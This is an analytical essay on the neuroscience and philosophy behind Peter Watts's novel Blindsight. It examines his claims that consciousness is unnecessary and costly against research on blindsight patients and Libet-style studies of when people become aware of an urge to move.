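# The scientific sources behind Peter Watts's case against consciousness

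## Watts's argument and what his notes cite

Peter Watts is a Canadian science-fiction writer who trained as a marine biologist. He completed a doctorate on harbour seals at the University of British Columbia in 1991 and published his first novel in 1999. In *Blindsight* (2006), a novel about a first meeting with aliens, he supposes that intelligence does not need consciousness and might do better without it. In a section after the story headed "Notes and References" (the Notes), he explains the research he drew on and gives 144 numbered references. Watts said in an interview in Obrist's *God Is A Virus* that a university had made the novel required reading in a neuroscience course.

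Discussions of Watts's argument usually bring in the work of Lawrence Weiskrantz, Benjamin Libet, Thomas Metzinger and Julian Jaynes, but Weiskrantz and Jaynes do not appear in his references. Weiskrantz studied blindsight, the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex to respond correctly to things they deny seeing. Libet timed the brain activity that precedes voluntary movement. Metzinger, a philosopher, argued that what people call the self is a model in the brain, which the organism does not recognise as a model. Jaynes, a psychologist, proposed that people before about 1000 BC could not introspect and obeyed hallucinated voices. Watts also added some experiments on unconscious choice at the last minute.

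In the novel, a ship carries a small crew of specialists to the far edge of the solar system, where they find an alien vessel that calls itself Rorschach. It answers their calls in fluent English, which it has learned from human radio traffic, but the crew's linguist works out that it understands none of the conversation. The creatures on board, which the crew call scramblers, are more intelligent than humans but have no conscious experience. By the end, the narrator has begun to suspect that humans are unusual in being conscious.

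### Intelligence, consciousness and self-awareness

Intelligence here means flexible problem solving, which an observer can judge by what a system can do. Consciousness, which Watts often calls sentience, means subjective experience, such as how a toothache feels. A thermostat presumably has none. Self-awareness is narrower and means that a system represents itself as a self. A newborn baby may well feel pain without representing itself this way, in which case it is conscious but not self-aware.

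Watts separates intelligence from consciousness with some care, but he is much looser about consciousness and self-awareness, and in the Notes he often swaps one for the other within a paragraph. He writes that aesthetics seem to need "some level of self-awareness" and, in the same sentence, that they may have started "the whole sentience ball rolling". When he discusses the drawbacks of consciousness, he says self-awareness is slow and uses a lot of resources. He also argues that an animal can understand the intentions of others without sentience, because it can track them without reflecting on itself. That does not follow, because a creature that never reflects on itself might still consciously see and feel pain.

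The slip weakens his evidence from apes most. Chimpanzees have a higher ratio of brain to body than orangutans, yet Watts reports that orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors consistently and chimpanzees only about half the time. If you squint, he writes, this suggests that sentience is a phase which the cleverer chimpanzees have begun to outgrow. But a mirror test measures whether an animal connects a reflection with its own body, so a chimpanzee that fails may still feel everything an orangutan feels. Watts adds that humans break the pattern, "if it even is a pattern".

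### The three claims

Watts calls the part of the Notes headed "Sentience/Intelligence" the heart of the book. The case he makes there comes down to three claims:

1. Intelligence is possible without consciousness.
2. In humans, consciousness does little.
3. Consciousness costs more than it is worth.

Claim 1 is about what is possible. Watts reminds readers that he has spent a book arguing that "intelligence and sentience are different things". The scramblers illustrate this but are no evidence for it, because he made them up. His real support is a test he described to Obrist, which is to take any job that someone assigns to consciousness and ask whether you can imagine a nonconscious system doing it. He kept finding that he could. The test is weak because people can imagine plenty of things that turn out to be impossible, and the one exception Watts allows in the Notes, the appreciation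 of beauty, is already a kind of experience, which a nonconscious system could hardly have. Even a sound proof of claim 1 would settle little about human beings, who might need consciousness for jobs that other systems do without it, just as pigeons need to flap to fly although aeroplanes don't.

In claim 2, Watts writes that under routine conditions, human consciousness "does little beyond taking memos" from a far richer unconscious, approving them and taking the credit. He adds that a gatekeeper in the brain's anterior cingulate cortex does nothing except stop the conscious self from interfering. He cites three papers for this. One is titled *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*. Conflict monitoring means detecting that two responses compete and that the task therefore needs more control, which seems to be a different function from keeping consciousness out.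 Watts also gives too little attention to his qualification about routine conditions. A person might leave a familiar drive home to unconscious processes and still need consciousness for whatever is new.

Claim 3 is what makes the novel frightening. In the Notes Watts asks whether consciousness is "more trouble than it's worth", and he gives several reasons to think so. Conscious processing is slow and uses energy, and attention to one's own inner states distracts from threats and opportunities outside. Pleasure can also stop serving survival, as with the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they starved. He also cites an experiment in which clever fruit flies lost out to stupid ones in competition for food. He admits that this concerns intelligence, not sentience, but argues that both use a lot of energy. That may be so, but the Notes contain no figure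 for how much energy consciousness uses beyond the brain activity that goes with it.

"Worth" in claim 3 means value for survival and reproduction. Watts does not consider his own consciousness worthless to him. In scifi.bg's *An interview with Peter Watts*, he explained this by comparing consciousness to a tapeworm. The host would be better off without the tapeworm, but no tapeworm has ever flushed itself out for the host's sake.

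An obvious objection is that natural selection should have removed consciousness if it were such a burden. Watts grants that people who argue this way are "probably right", but answers that the dodo could have reasoned the same way a thousand years ago. His answer is fair, since an animal's survival so far does not prove that it has no burdensome traits, but it gives no reason to think that consciousness is one of them.

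Claims 2 and 3 are also hard to reconcile, which is a more serious difficulty. A reader commenting on Watts's blog post *False Prophecy* (2015) asked how the conscious self can get in the way if it is only a spectator. Another reader suggested that it might simply waste energy. That would reconcile claim 2 with the metabolic part of claim 3, but not with the part about distraction. If consciousness distracts an animal, it changes the animal's behaviour, and if it can change behaviour for the worse, it could presumably also change it for the better.

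### What is in the references

Most of the 144 references in Watts's notes have nothing to do with consciousness. The section "Sentience/Intelligence" contains 29 of them, and another 28 are in "Sleight of Mind", which covers the tricks and failures of perception and the sense of being in control. The remaining 87 cover subjects such as antimatter, brown dwarfs, alien metabolism and the biology of vampires, since the ship's commander is a vampire with a pseudo-scientific origin. The first reference is a link to Watts's own spoof lecture on vampire biology.

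Watts names two books as his main sources on the mind. He calls Metzinger's *Being No One* (2003) the toughest book he has ever read, and says he has not read all of it and has "no idea" whether Metzinger is right. He prefers it to competing books because it addresses why a first-person point of view should exist at all. He describes the other book, *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, as less ambitious, far easier to read, and more about free will than about consciousness. He writes that any statement in "Sentience/Intelligence" without a citation probably comes from one of these two books, so a reader checking one may have to search some 1,100 pages.

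Watts cites Libet only once, in a footnote to "Sleight of Mind" rather than in the section where he makes his main argument. The footnote cites a 1993 paper, followed by "but see" and two papers by other researchers. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues published their experiments on unconscious choice in 2006, while the novel was being copy-edited. Watts cites them at the very end of "Sentience/Intelligence" as "very timely experimental support", alongside a *New Scientist* news story about them. Several other sources in that section are also journalism. For instance, his source for the theory that young children are not sentient is an article in the *Toronto Star*.

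Weiskrantz's connection with the book is its title, the name of the condition he studied. Critics make the link to Jaynes. SF Encyclopedia's *Jaynes, Julian* places the nonconscious civilisation of *Blindsight* within Jaynes's pattern of speculation and finds more of Jaynes in parts of the sequel, *Echopraxia* (2014). It also lists Watts among authors whose use of Jaynes is unmistakable but usually implicit. For *Blindsight*, the entry points to a resemblance but does not show that Watts had Jaynes in mind when he wrote it.

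### How Watts rates his own evidence

Watts opens the Notes by joking that the references are there to persuade readers that he is not crazy or, failing that, to intimidate them into silence. Near the end he says plainly that the book is a thought experiment, "Nothing more", and that he hopes its premise is wrong.

He was blunter still in an online book-club conversation that John Knych published as *Peter Watts*. The transcript is undated but probably comes from the summer of 2025, because Watts mentions Neill Blomkamp's option on the novel, which became news that April, and a story that Lightspeed had run a couple of months before, and he has to rescue a cicada from his cat. He told the group that the references are mostly there "to cover my ass against nitpickers". He had sat through too many seminars where graduate students asked questions to make the speaker look foolish. He compared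 science to the Bible, saying that there are so many publications that a novelist can find a respectable paper to back almost any premise, including that the United States is literally conscious.

He also explained that he gathers his sources by a habit he kept for years, subscribing to the journal *Science* and putting a sticky note on anything that might be useful in a story, so more than forty of the 144 references are to that journal. References collected this way can show that someone credible held a view, but not how it fared against competing views, which readers would need to know to judge whether the novel's premise is true. Watts is sometimes more careful than his jokes suggest, though, as with the "but see" after Libet.

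Watts's idea began with an afterword by Richard Dawkins, not with the references. In the early 1990s, as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Guelph, Watts read a collection of natural-history essays that Dawkins had edited. In the afterword, Dawkins counted consciousness among the great unsolved problems of biology and observed that one can easily imagine a "meat robot" that does everything people do without being aware of any of it. Watts put the thought aside for more than a decade. He told Obrist that when he wrote the novel he expected to find a function for consciousness, and that it occurred to him only three quarters of the way through that there might be none.

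In *False Prophecy*, Watts claimed to have reached his premise "without reading over the shoulders of giants", though he allowed that he was probably not the first. Thomas Henry Huxley had already compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine in 1874. In the novel's Notes, Watts admits he was annoyed to discover that Wegner had made a point like his own about distraction in 1994. In the acknowledgments, he describes parts of the novel as a rejoinder to *Permanence*, a novel by Karl Schroeder, with whom he had discussed sentience and intelligence. Still, it seems fairly clear that Watts began with the premise, which came from a thought experiment and the needs of a plot, and brought in much of the research later to support it.

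### Changes of mind since 2006

Watts's confidence in claim 3 has varied. In the 2015 post, he responded to a large study that had failed to find any advantage for unconscious choice. He retreated to the position that nonconscious thinking is at least no worse than conscious thinking, giving up claim 3 but keeping claim 2. Some years later, in Sofia, he told scifi.bg that the evidence for consciousness as an impairment seemed "pretty strong", but later in the same interview he said he had "absolutely no idea" whether more awareness would make anyone worse at solving complex problems. He told Obrist that the case "has not yet been made" but is promising.

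*The Hidden Spring* (2021), by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, did make Watts reconsider his position. Solms argues that consciousness exists to deliver feelings, and that feelings measure needs such as food or safety. Only something with a stake in its own survival has needs, so only such a thing could be conscious. Watts had long held that consciousness and a survival drive were separate, and that a machine could become conscious without caring whether anyone switched it off. He told Obrist that if Solms is right, large parts of his earlier fiction and non-fiction no longer hold up. But he is not convinced. In *First Contact, Consciousness, and Artificial Intelligence*, he told McLaughlin (2024) that the brain registers a great many variables without feeling them, and that he could not see why hunger and fear should be different. He makes the same complaint about a theory he likes better,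 Ezequiel Morsella's proposal that consciousness is where the brain settles conflicting commands to the muscles. Watts noted that Morsella himself concedes one could imagine a nonconscious system doing that. Watts also reminded McLaughlin that he has no formal training in neuroscience.

The larger shift is that Watts now takes seriously panpsychism, the idea that consciousness is a basic property of matter, like mass or charge. He told Knych's group that he had first thought it a cop-out, no better than magical elves. Then it struck him that physicists accept other properties as fundamental without explaining them, and that nothing in physics accounts for electricity in meat "waking up". He does not endorse panpsychism, and he hopes that rocks feel nothing when he kicks them.

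Watts has not said much about how panpsychism would affect the novel. If all matter is conscious to some degree, then so are the scramblers, and claim 1 fails as stated. A defender could restate it, since many panpsychists deny that a collection of conscious particles must be conscious as a whole, and a scrambler might be a collection that is not. Claim 3 would need more revision, because natural selection cannot remove a property that all matter has. Claim 2 would be largely unaffected, and Watts told McLaughlin that panpsychism fits nicely with the idea of consciousness as a by-product.

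Watts also uses computers to support claim 1, but less firmly than he once did. In the comments under *False Prophecy* he cited chess programs, "presumably nonconscious", as proof that such problems do not require consciousness. The example works only if that presumption is correct. Knych's group later asked him about language models and a line in the novel that distinguishes pattern matching from comprehension. Watts replied that perhaps the two are the same, since nobody knows what comprehension is, and he declined to rule out that current models are conscious to some extent.

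Watts told Knych's group that whether consciousness has any function is still unsettled, and that he thinks he is in the minority in doubting that it does.

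## Blindsight: responding to what one denies seeing

If people with blindsight really have no experience of the things they respond to, human vision can partly function without consciousness, which would support claims 1 and 2. The Notes don't mention Weiskrantz, so a reader can compare the research only with the novel.

### The blind field and the guessing test

Most visual information travels from the eyes through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. The left V1 handles the right half of the scene and the right V1 handles the left half. Someone who loses the left V1 therefore goes blind to everything on the right in both eyes, even though the eyes themselves still work. Clinicians map this blind field by having the patient look straight ahead and press a button whenever they see a small flash of light.

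The patient hardly ever presses when the stimulus is in the blind field. Researchers then offer two answers, such as X or O, and insist on one of them every time, rather than asking whether the patient sees anything. Patients usually protest that they are only guessing. If no visual information were getting through, they would be right about half the time. A patient who does reliably better than that, and still denies seeing anything, has blindsight.

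The information can bypass V1 in more than one way. In a review of the field, Weiskrantz noted that in monkeys it still reaches many other visual areas after V1 is gone. One route, which evolved much earlier, runs from the eye to the midbrain. Another runs from the relay straight to V5, an area of cortex that specialises in motion. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, published in January 2025, compared brain damage across a fairly large group of patients and found that residual vision depended on the nerve fibres next to V5. According to *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*, a small surviving island of V1 explains the residual vision of some patients, but others have blindsight with no working V1 at all.

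### DB, GY and TN

Weiskrantz and his colleagues published their study of a patient known as DB in 1974. DB had damage to the right V1 and reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the experiments. The researchers first asked DB to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he reached with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell X from O and horizontal lines from vertical ones well above chance, and he improved as the shapes got bigger. Scientific American reports that DB was astonished, because he had thought his answers were random. The case is weakened by the lack of a careful map of his damage, which nobody has made because he has metal clips in his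 brain.

Researchers have studied GY more than any other blindsight patient. A traffic accident at the age of eight destroyed almost all of his left V1, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. The philosopher Ian Phillips reviews decades of tests on him in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). In some conditions, GY judged the direction of motion correctly nearly every time. In one experiment, a black circle flashed during one of two short intervals and GY had to say which. When he knew where to expect the circle, he was right on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another. But he also reported some awareness on more than 60% of those trials, so the results are poor evidence of vision without awareness.

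Weiskrantz divided blindsight into two types to account for such reports. In type 1 the patient is aware of nothing, while in type 2 the patient has some feeling that something happened but would not call it seeing. The distinction matters for Watts because only type 1 would be vision with no experience at all.

TN lost V1 on both sides, so neither half of his visual field was intact. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues asked him to walk down a cluttered corridor without his cane, after telling him it was empty. He agreed reluctantly, and a researcher walked behind in case he stumbled, according to Hanover College's teaching page on the case. He walked around the obstacles unaided, without having been asked to guess where they were.

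### The scene in the novel

Watts explains blindsight in a scene set inside Rorschach, where strong magnetic fields disturb the explorers' brains. Isaac Szpindel, the crew's biologist, suddenly goes blind and shouts for someone to throw him something. A crewmate lobs a spare battery, and Szpindel reaches for it and almost catches it before it bounces off the wall. He later tells the narrator that his brain was still processing the image but he couldn't access it, so his brain stem took over. He had "a sense of where to reach", and his arm did not move by itself.

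Much of this fits the patients. A sense of where to reach is closer to type 2 than to type 1, DB was good at reaching, and patients often detect motion more easily than still objects. The magnetic cause also has some basis, since researchers have reported similar effects in healthy people after applying magnetic pulses over the visual cortex, though *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes that others attribute these effects to how people report what they see. Szpindel, who knows about blindsight, also has to ask for the throw, and so sets up his own guessing test.

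The near-catch is still generous, because catching a small battery in flight, moments after going blind, is much harder than pointing at a light. Trevethan and colleagues wrote that patients often need large, high-contrast, flickering or moving stimuli to detect anything, and that small changes to a stimulus can make a dramatic difference. In *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998), Marcel tested two people with a blind right field. When they reached for objects there, they shaped their hands to match the objects at a rate well above chance, which gives the scene some support. But when they had to pick which of six letters had appeared, they beat chance only modestly.

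The narrator's explanation departs further from the evidence. He looks the condition up and finds "a whole other self" in the brain stem, independent of the rest and much quicker to react to threats. DB and GY were choosing, with no need to hurry, between two answers an experimenter had given them, which is not evidence of a second self or a faster one. The brain stem also may not account for all of blindsight, since V5 is part of the cortex.

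### Acting without a prompt

People with blindsight rarely use what is in the blind field unless someone tells them to guess. Marcel once remarked that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water there. If claim 2 were true, one might expect people with blindsight to get on much as sighted people do, apart from reporting that they see nothing, but most do not. If the difference is due to consciousness, then consciousness does something important by making information available for a person to act on unprompted.

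In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a blindsight patient who has learned to prompt himself, and called the condition superblindsight. The patient has no visual experience of an X in his blind field, but the knowledge that it is there comes to him, much as the answer to a problem can pop into one's head, and he can use it to reason and act. Block did not think such a patient existed. He wanted to show that having information available for thought and action is different from having an experience. A real superblindsighter would be far better evidence for Watts's case than DB, because he would use vision freely without the experience.

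Among the human cases, TN comes closest to a superblindsighter, because he avoided the obstacles without being asked to. But he was already walking, and steering around things takes much less initiative than noticing a glass and deciding to drink. Helen, a monkey whose V1 Weiskrantz had removed, went further, though at first she seemed completely blind. Nicholas Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that he sat and played with her, offering treats whenever she tried to respond to him by sight. Within hours she was taking apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. Helen acted as freely as a superblindsighter would, but she could not tell anyone whether she saw the peanuts.

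Prompts are also difficult to use as evidence in either direction because losing V1 takes away much visual information as well as the experience of seeing. A patient might ignore the glass because the information is too poor to identify it. Phillips adds that nobody reaches for a glass they do not believe is there. Someone who needs a lot of evidence before saying "I see it" may need just as much before acting.

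### The case for poor but conscious vision

On this view, people with blindsight do see, though very badly and in an unusual way, and they deny it because they are cautious about what to call seeing. John Campion and colleagues made a similar argument in 1983. The argument depends on signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person can tell a stimulus from a blank and how much evidence that person needs before saying "yes" (the response criterion).

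Suppose each trial produces a randomly varying amount of activity in the visual system, and stimuli produce more on average than blanks. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d'. Let d' be 1.5 and put zero midway between the averages, so that blanks average −0.75 and stimuli +0.75. A neutral person says "yes" to anything above zero. A cautious person might say "yes" only above 1.5. That threshold is 0.75 standard deviations above the stimulus average and 2.25 above the blank average, so this person says "yes" to about 23% of stimuli and about 1% of blanks.

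In a forced choice between two intervals, one of which contains the stimulus, the same person needs no criterion and can pick the interval with more activity. The two averages differ by 1.5, and the difference between two random amounts has a standard deviation of √2. The person is therefore right whenever a standard normal variable falls below 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, which happens about 86% of the time.

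| Criterion (d' = 1.5) | "Yes" to stimuli | "Yes" to blanks | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77% | 23% | 86% |
| 1.5 above neutral | 23% | 1% | 86% |
| 2 above neutral | 11% | 0.3% | 86% |

The people in the bottom two rows would appear to have blindsight, yet they have exactly the same visual information as the person in the top row. The bottom row is plausible. In 1998, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured GY's criterion at about 2 when he had to answer yes or no and about 0 in forced choice. For moving stimuli, that change of criterion explained the whole gap between his denials and his performance.

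If patients are merely cautious, a differently worded question should get them to report seeing more. In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press a button when he saw something, and he almost never pressed for lights in his blind field. When they asked him to press when he was "aware of something", he pressed for lights across large parts of it. Zeki and ffytche found in *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) that GY's accuracy rose and fell with his reported awareness. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in another patient, GR, but a third experiment gave evidence that GR's vision was conscious but badly degraded.

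### The reply

Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but argue that this awareness is often too vague to explain their performance. Knowing that something appeared does not tell you whether it was an X or an O. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, asked the patient SL both to discriminate stimuli and to describe her experience of them, and Phillips counts her case in his favour. But Michel and Lau point out that she performed at chance in four of the five tasks, though she reported awareness more than half the time. Her reports can hardly have reflected the features she was supposed to be judging.

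Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues made the images in GY's good field fainter until he did equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and only 3% in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field, so he does not seem to have been more timid there. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely in that field, which means he knew he was doing well overall but was less able to tell which answers were right.

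Phillips replies that equal scores do not require equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell by which lamp is lit that a traffic light means stop, and will do as well as anyone else while seeing something different. GY might likewise have used experiences so odd that he would not call them visual. That is possible, but Phillips would still have to explain why GY's reports changed with contrast, speed or position within the blind field when his accuracy did not change to match.

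The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a rule for answering. Michel and Lau suggest that there is also a perceptual criterion, a level of brain activity below which a person experiences nothing. For example, cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, without causing a hallucination. After damage to V1, the activity might stay below that level but still be enough for a good guess. The numbers in the table would be the same, but the person saying "no" would be telling the truth. Michel and Lau cite work on mice in which changing the activity of cells in V1 shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on sensitivity. The activity was changed unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for the mice to have adjusted their strategy.

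With still images, GY did better in forced choice than his yes-or-no answers predicted, even after Azzopardi and Cowey allowed for his criterion. An unconscious signal that he could use only when guessing would explain this. So would a criterion that drifts from trial to trial, because drift makes a person look less sensitive than they are. Both sides can accept that his criterion drifted, so the result doesn't settle whether he consciously saw the images. Michel and Lau think it drifted because GY had no experience of still images to anchor his answers, while Phillips thinks he had the experience but lacked a stable way of judging it.

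Phillips has the simpler theory and is right that a denial does not prove an absence of experience. Michel and Lau make the stronger case that ordinary caution cannot account for GY. However, the difference between 43% and 3% shows only that awareness was reduced, and some may have remained.

### Studies since 2025

Recent studies suggest that pure type 1 blindsight is uncommon. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, published in December 2025, tested eight patients. All of them reported at least occasional vision or another sensation in the blind field, though four did so on fewer than 10% of trials. In June 2026, *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* reported a strong correlation between performance and awareness before training, and concluded that the classical definition of blindsight may not fit most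 of the participants. Six months of training made them aware of the stimuli more often, but still on less than half of trials. Phillips would expect these findings, but Michel and Lau can reply that true blindsight was always supposed to be rare, and that an average over many patients cannot rule it out in a single patient.

Animal studies can trace the pathways better than they can determine what the animal experiences. In April 2026, *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* reported that removing V1 left 14 of 16 mice blind by its test, and that 8 of the 14 behaved as if they had blindsight. Their behavior does not establish whether they saw anything. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, from October 2026, notes that a monkey cannot explicitly deny seeing something it has just responded to.

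### What blindsight supports on each reading

If Phillips is right, the patients choose correctly because they consciously see a little, and they fail to act unprompted because they are cautious. Blindsight would then not support Watts's case. Claims 1 and 2 could still be true, but Watts would need other evidence for them.

If Michel and Lau are right, people can make some visual choices without being conscious of the features they are choosing between. This falls well short of claim 1, because telling X from O is not flexible problem solving, and the person doing it is awake, understands the instructions and is conscious of many other things. Blindsight also gives little support to claim 3. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* mentions that patients can do better in the blind field than in the good one with certain stimuli. But damage that rearranges the visual system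 might sharpen one ability while ruining others, and nothing shows that losing consciousness caused the improvement.

The same reading creates a problem for claim 2. In 2008 Persaud and Cowey asked GY whether the upper or lower part of his blind field was the one where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. At high contrast he wrongly chose the pattern's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as the 64% when he was trying to find it. They concluded that the information was unconscious, because he would otherwise have used it to follow the instruction. Phillips thinks GY went with his strongest hunch unless he was sure he saw the pattern. But if Persaud and Cowey are right, GY could use unconscious information to point at the pattern but not to avoid it. Watts could answer that his claim is about routine conditions and this task is hardly routine. He would then be conceding that consciousness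 helps people use what they know in a new way, which is a large part of intelligence.

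## Libet's timing experiments and the research on unconscious choice

Libet's experiments suggest that the brain starts a voluntary movement before the person is conscious of wanting to make it. They concern people's own decisions, and they seem to support claim 2, that consciousness does little, more directly than blindsight does.

### The 1983 experiment

Libet started from the readiness potential, a slow rise in electrical activity over the motor areas that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. He wanted to know whether the conscious wish to move also comes that early.

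Libet, Gleason and colleagues recruited six college students for *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983) and analysed the results of five. Each student watched a spot of light circle an on-screen clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They let the spot go round once, then flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. Most of the time, their instructions were to let the urge "appear on its own", without planning. After each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, and electrodes on the forearm timed the start of muscle activity. A single readiness potential is too faint to make out, so the researchers averaged 40 trials at a time.

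When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the urge they reported came about 200 milliseconds before. To check how accurately the students read the clock, the researchers also gave faint pulses to the skin at random times and asked when each had occurred. On average, the students placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error puts the urge about 150 milliseconds before muscle activity and widens the gap between the readiness potential and the urge to about 400 milliseconds.

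The students also reported when they became aware of actually moving, and on average they put this about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. This result should have made readers cautious about the clock. Libet and colleagues suggested that the students were aware of the outgoing command rather than the movement, but the students may just have been unable to time such things to within a tenth of a second.

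Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously, but they left room for conscious control. A person might still veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds, and the students said they had sometimes felt an urge and suppressed it. The result also did not cover actions that people think over first. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet argued that the findings do not exclude free will, because consciousness could still stop a voluntary act even if it did not start it.

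The veto is awkward for claim 2 because it gives consciousness a job. Watts leaves it out of the Notes, but years later, in the comments under *False Prophecy*, he compared it to a senate that can cancel decisions made nonconsciously. He said nobody had explained why that senate has to be self-aware. That is a fair question, but it bears on claim 1, whether a nonconscious system could do the same job. Even if one could, claim 2 has a problem if consciousness does cancel decisions in humans.

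### Watts's version

In Libet's data, brain activity comes first, then the reported urge to move, and then the movement. Watts gets this order wrong in the Notes, where he writes that "the body begins to act before the brain even 'decides' to move". Libet and colleagues also put "decides" in quotation marks, but they write that the brain "decides" before there is any reportable awareness of a decision. Watts probably meant the conscious mind when he wrote "the brain". Taken literally, though, his sentence means that the movement starts before anyone could veto it.

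In the first of the two papers cited after "but see" in Watts's footnote, Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer (1999) tested eight people on a version of Libet's task. If the readiness potential causes the urge, it should start early on trials where the urge comes early, but they found that it started later on those trials. The onset of a later signal, the extra activity on the side of the brain opposite the moving hand, did roughly vary with the timing of the urge. However, Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) report in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* that a 2013 repetition found no such relationship.

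In the second paper (2003), the psychologist Max Velmans accepts that preconscious processes determine what people do, but argues that their choices can still be free because those processes belong to the person as much as the conscious ones do. This counts against Watts's remark that free will "begins to look a teeny bit silly", but not against claim 2. Neither paper supports the view that consciousness starts the movement.

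### Noise that looks like preparation

The most serious challenge to Libet's conclusion came from Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*. They proposed that most of the readiness potential is random fluctuation, which looks like preparation because of how researchers average it. In their model, activity u in the motor system changes over each short time step dt by

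du = (I − ku)dt + cξ√dt

Here I is a weak, constant input that comes from the person's agreement to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and the last term is random noise of strength c. The person moves when the activity, u, reaches a threshold.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, let I be 0.1, k be 0.5 per second and c be 0.1. Activity climbs from zero over a few seconds and levels off where the leak cancels the push, at I/k = 0.2. Noise makes it fluctuate around that level with a standard deviation of c/√(2k), which is 0.1. If the threshold is 0.3, the push alone can never raise activity that far, so the movement starts only when a random upswing carries activity to the threshold.

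Researchers line up many trials at the moment of movement, when activity in every trial is at the threshold, and average backwards. Just before that moment, activity in most trials is close to the threshold, because it leaks away slowly and cannot jump far in an instant. Further back, it is scattered around 0.2. The average therefore climbs smoothly towards the threshold, even though there was no moment in any trial when preparation began. Upswings that fell short of the threshold produced no movement to mark them, so they are not lined up at their peaks.

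Libet and colleagues had considered a similar possibility, that random activity might have to reach a threshold and that the crossing might coincide with the urge. They replied that something must still have biased the activity when the readiness potential began. In Schurger's model nothing needs to happen then, because the push has been there since the start of the trial. The decision falls roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, which, as *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* points out, is near the time when people report first being aware of it. The model therefore removes most of the interval in which the brain had supposedly decided without the person's awareness.

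The model also led to a prediction that the older view did not. If a sound interrupts people at random while they wait, and they have to respond at once, those whose activity happens to be high are nearest the threshold and should respond fastest. Their responses should therefore follow a slow build-up that began well before the sound, even if they were not preparing to move. Schurger and colleagues found this in a second experiment.

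Random fluctuation may be only part of the explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues found that brain activity became less variable from trial to trial before self-initiated actions, which suggests some consistent preparation. Recordings from single neurons are also harder to explain as a product of averaging. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They could predict the decision on individual trials from a group of neurons in one motor area, with over 80% accuracy, half a second before the reported urge. But activity that has drifted close to a threshold would also help to predict a movement, even if no decision had been made.

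Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tested whether the early readiness potential is related to awareness. Participants pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On some trials a tone told them to stop, and they then said whether they had been preparing to move. In the 20 people whose data the researchers analysed, the readiness potential before the tone did not differ between yes and no answers. A difference appeared only when the researchers included trials where people had been too far along to stop, which may explain why earlier studies had found one. The results did not fit a model in which an unconscious decision starts the build-up, but they did fit one in which activity accumulates randomly, provided people based their answers on how that activity changed after the tone. People might instead have based their answers on a different brain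 signal.

### Choices that matter

Libet's subjects chose when to flick a wrist, a choice with no consequences. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. In some trials the choice decided which charity would receive a real donation, and in others both would get the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the ones that affected the donation. So even if Libet was right about wrist movements, his result may not extend to the decisions people most want to credit to consciousness.

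Participants in these experiments had also already decided to move when they agreed to the task, well before any readiness potential began. *The performance of mind*, published in January 2026, argues that only their awareness of the exact moment lags behind. This fits Watts's qualification that consciousness does little "under routine conditions", but it still gives consciousness a role in setting up the routine.

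### Can people time an urge?

Libet's basic finding has held up. Braun and colleagues pooled nearly 40 studies in 2021, and Triggiani and colleagues summarise the results. The averages below are in milliseconds, and negative numbers mean the event came before the movement.

| Event | Libet and colleagues, 1983 | Braun and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | −550 | −698 |
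| Reported urge | −200 | −122 |
| Reported awareness of moving | −85 | +13 |

Only six of the pooled published studies gave figures for the readiness potential, compared with 33 for the urge. But the readiness potential still comes before the urge, as Libet found, and the dispute is over what the numbers mean.

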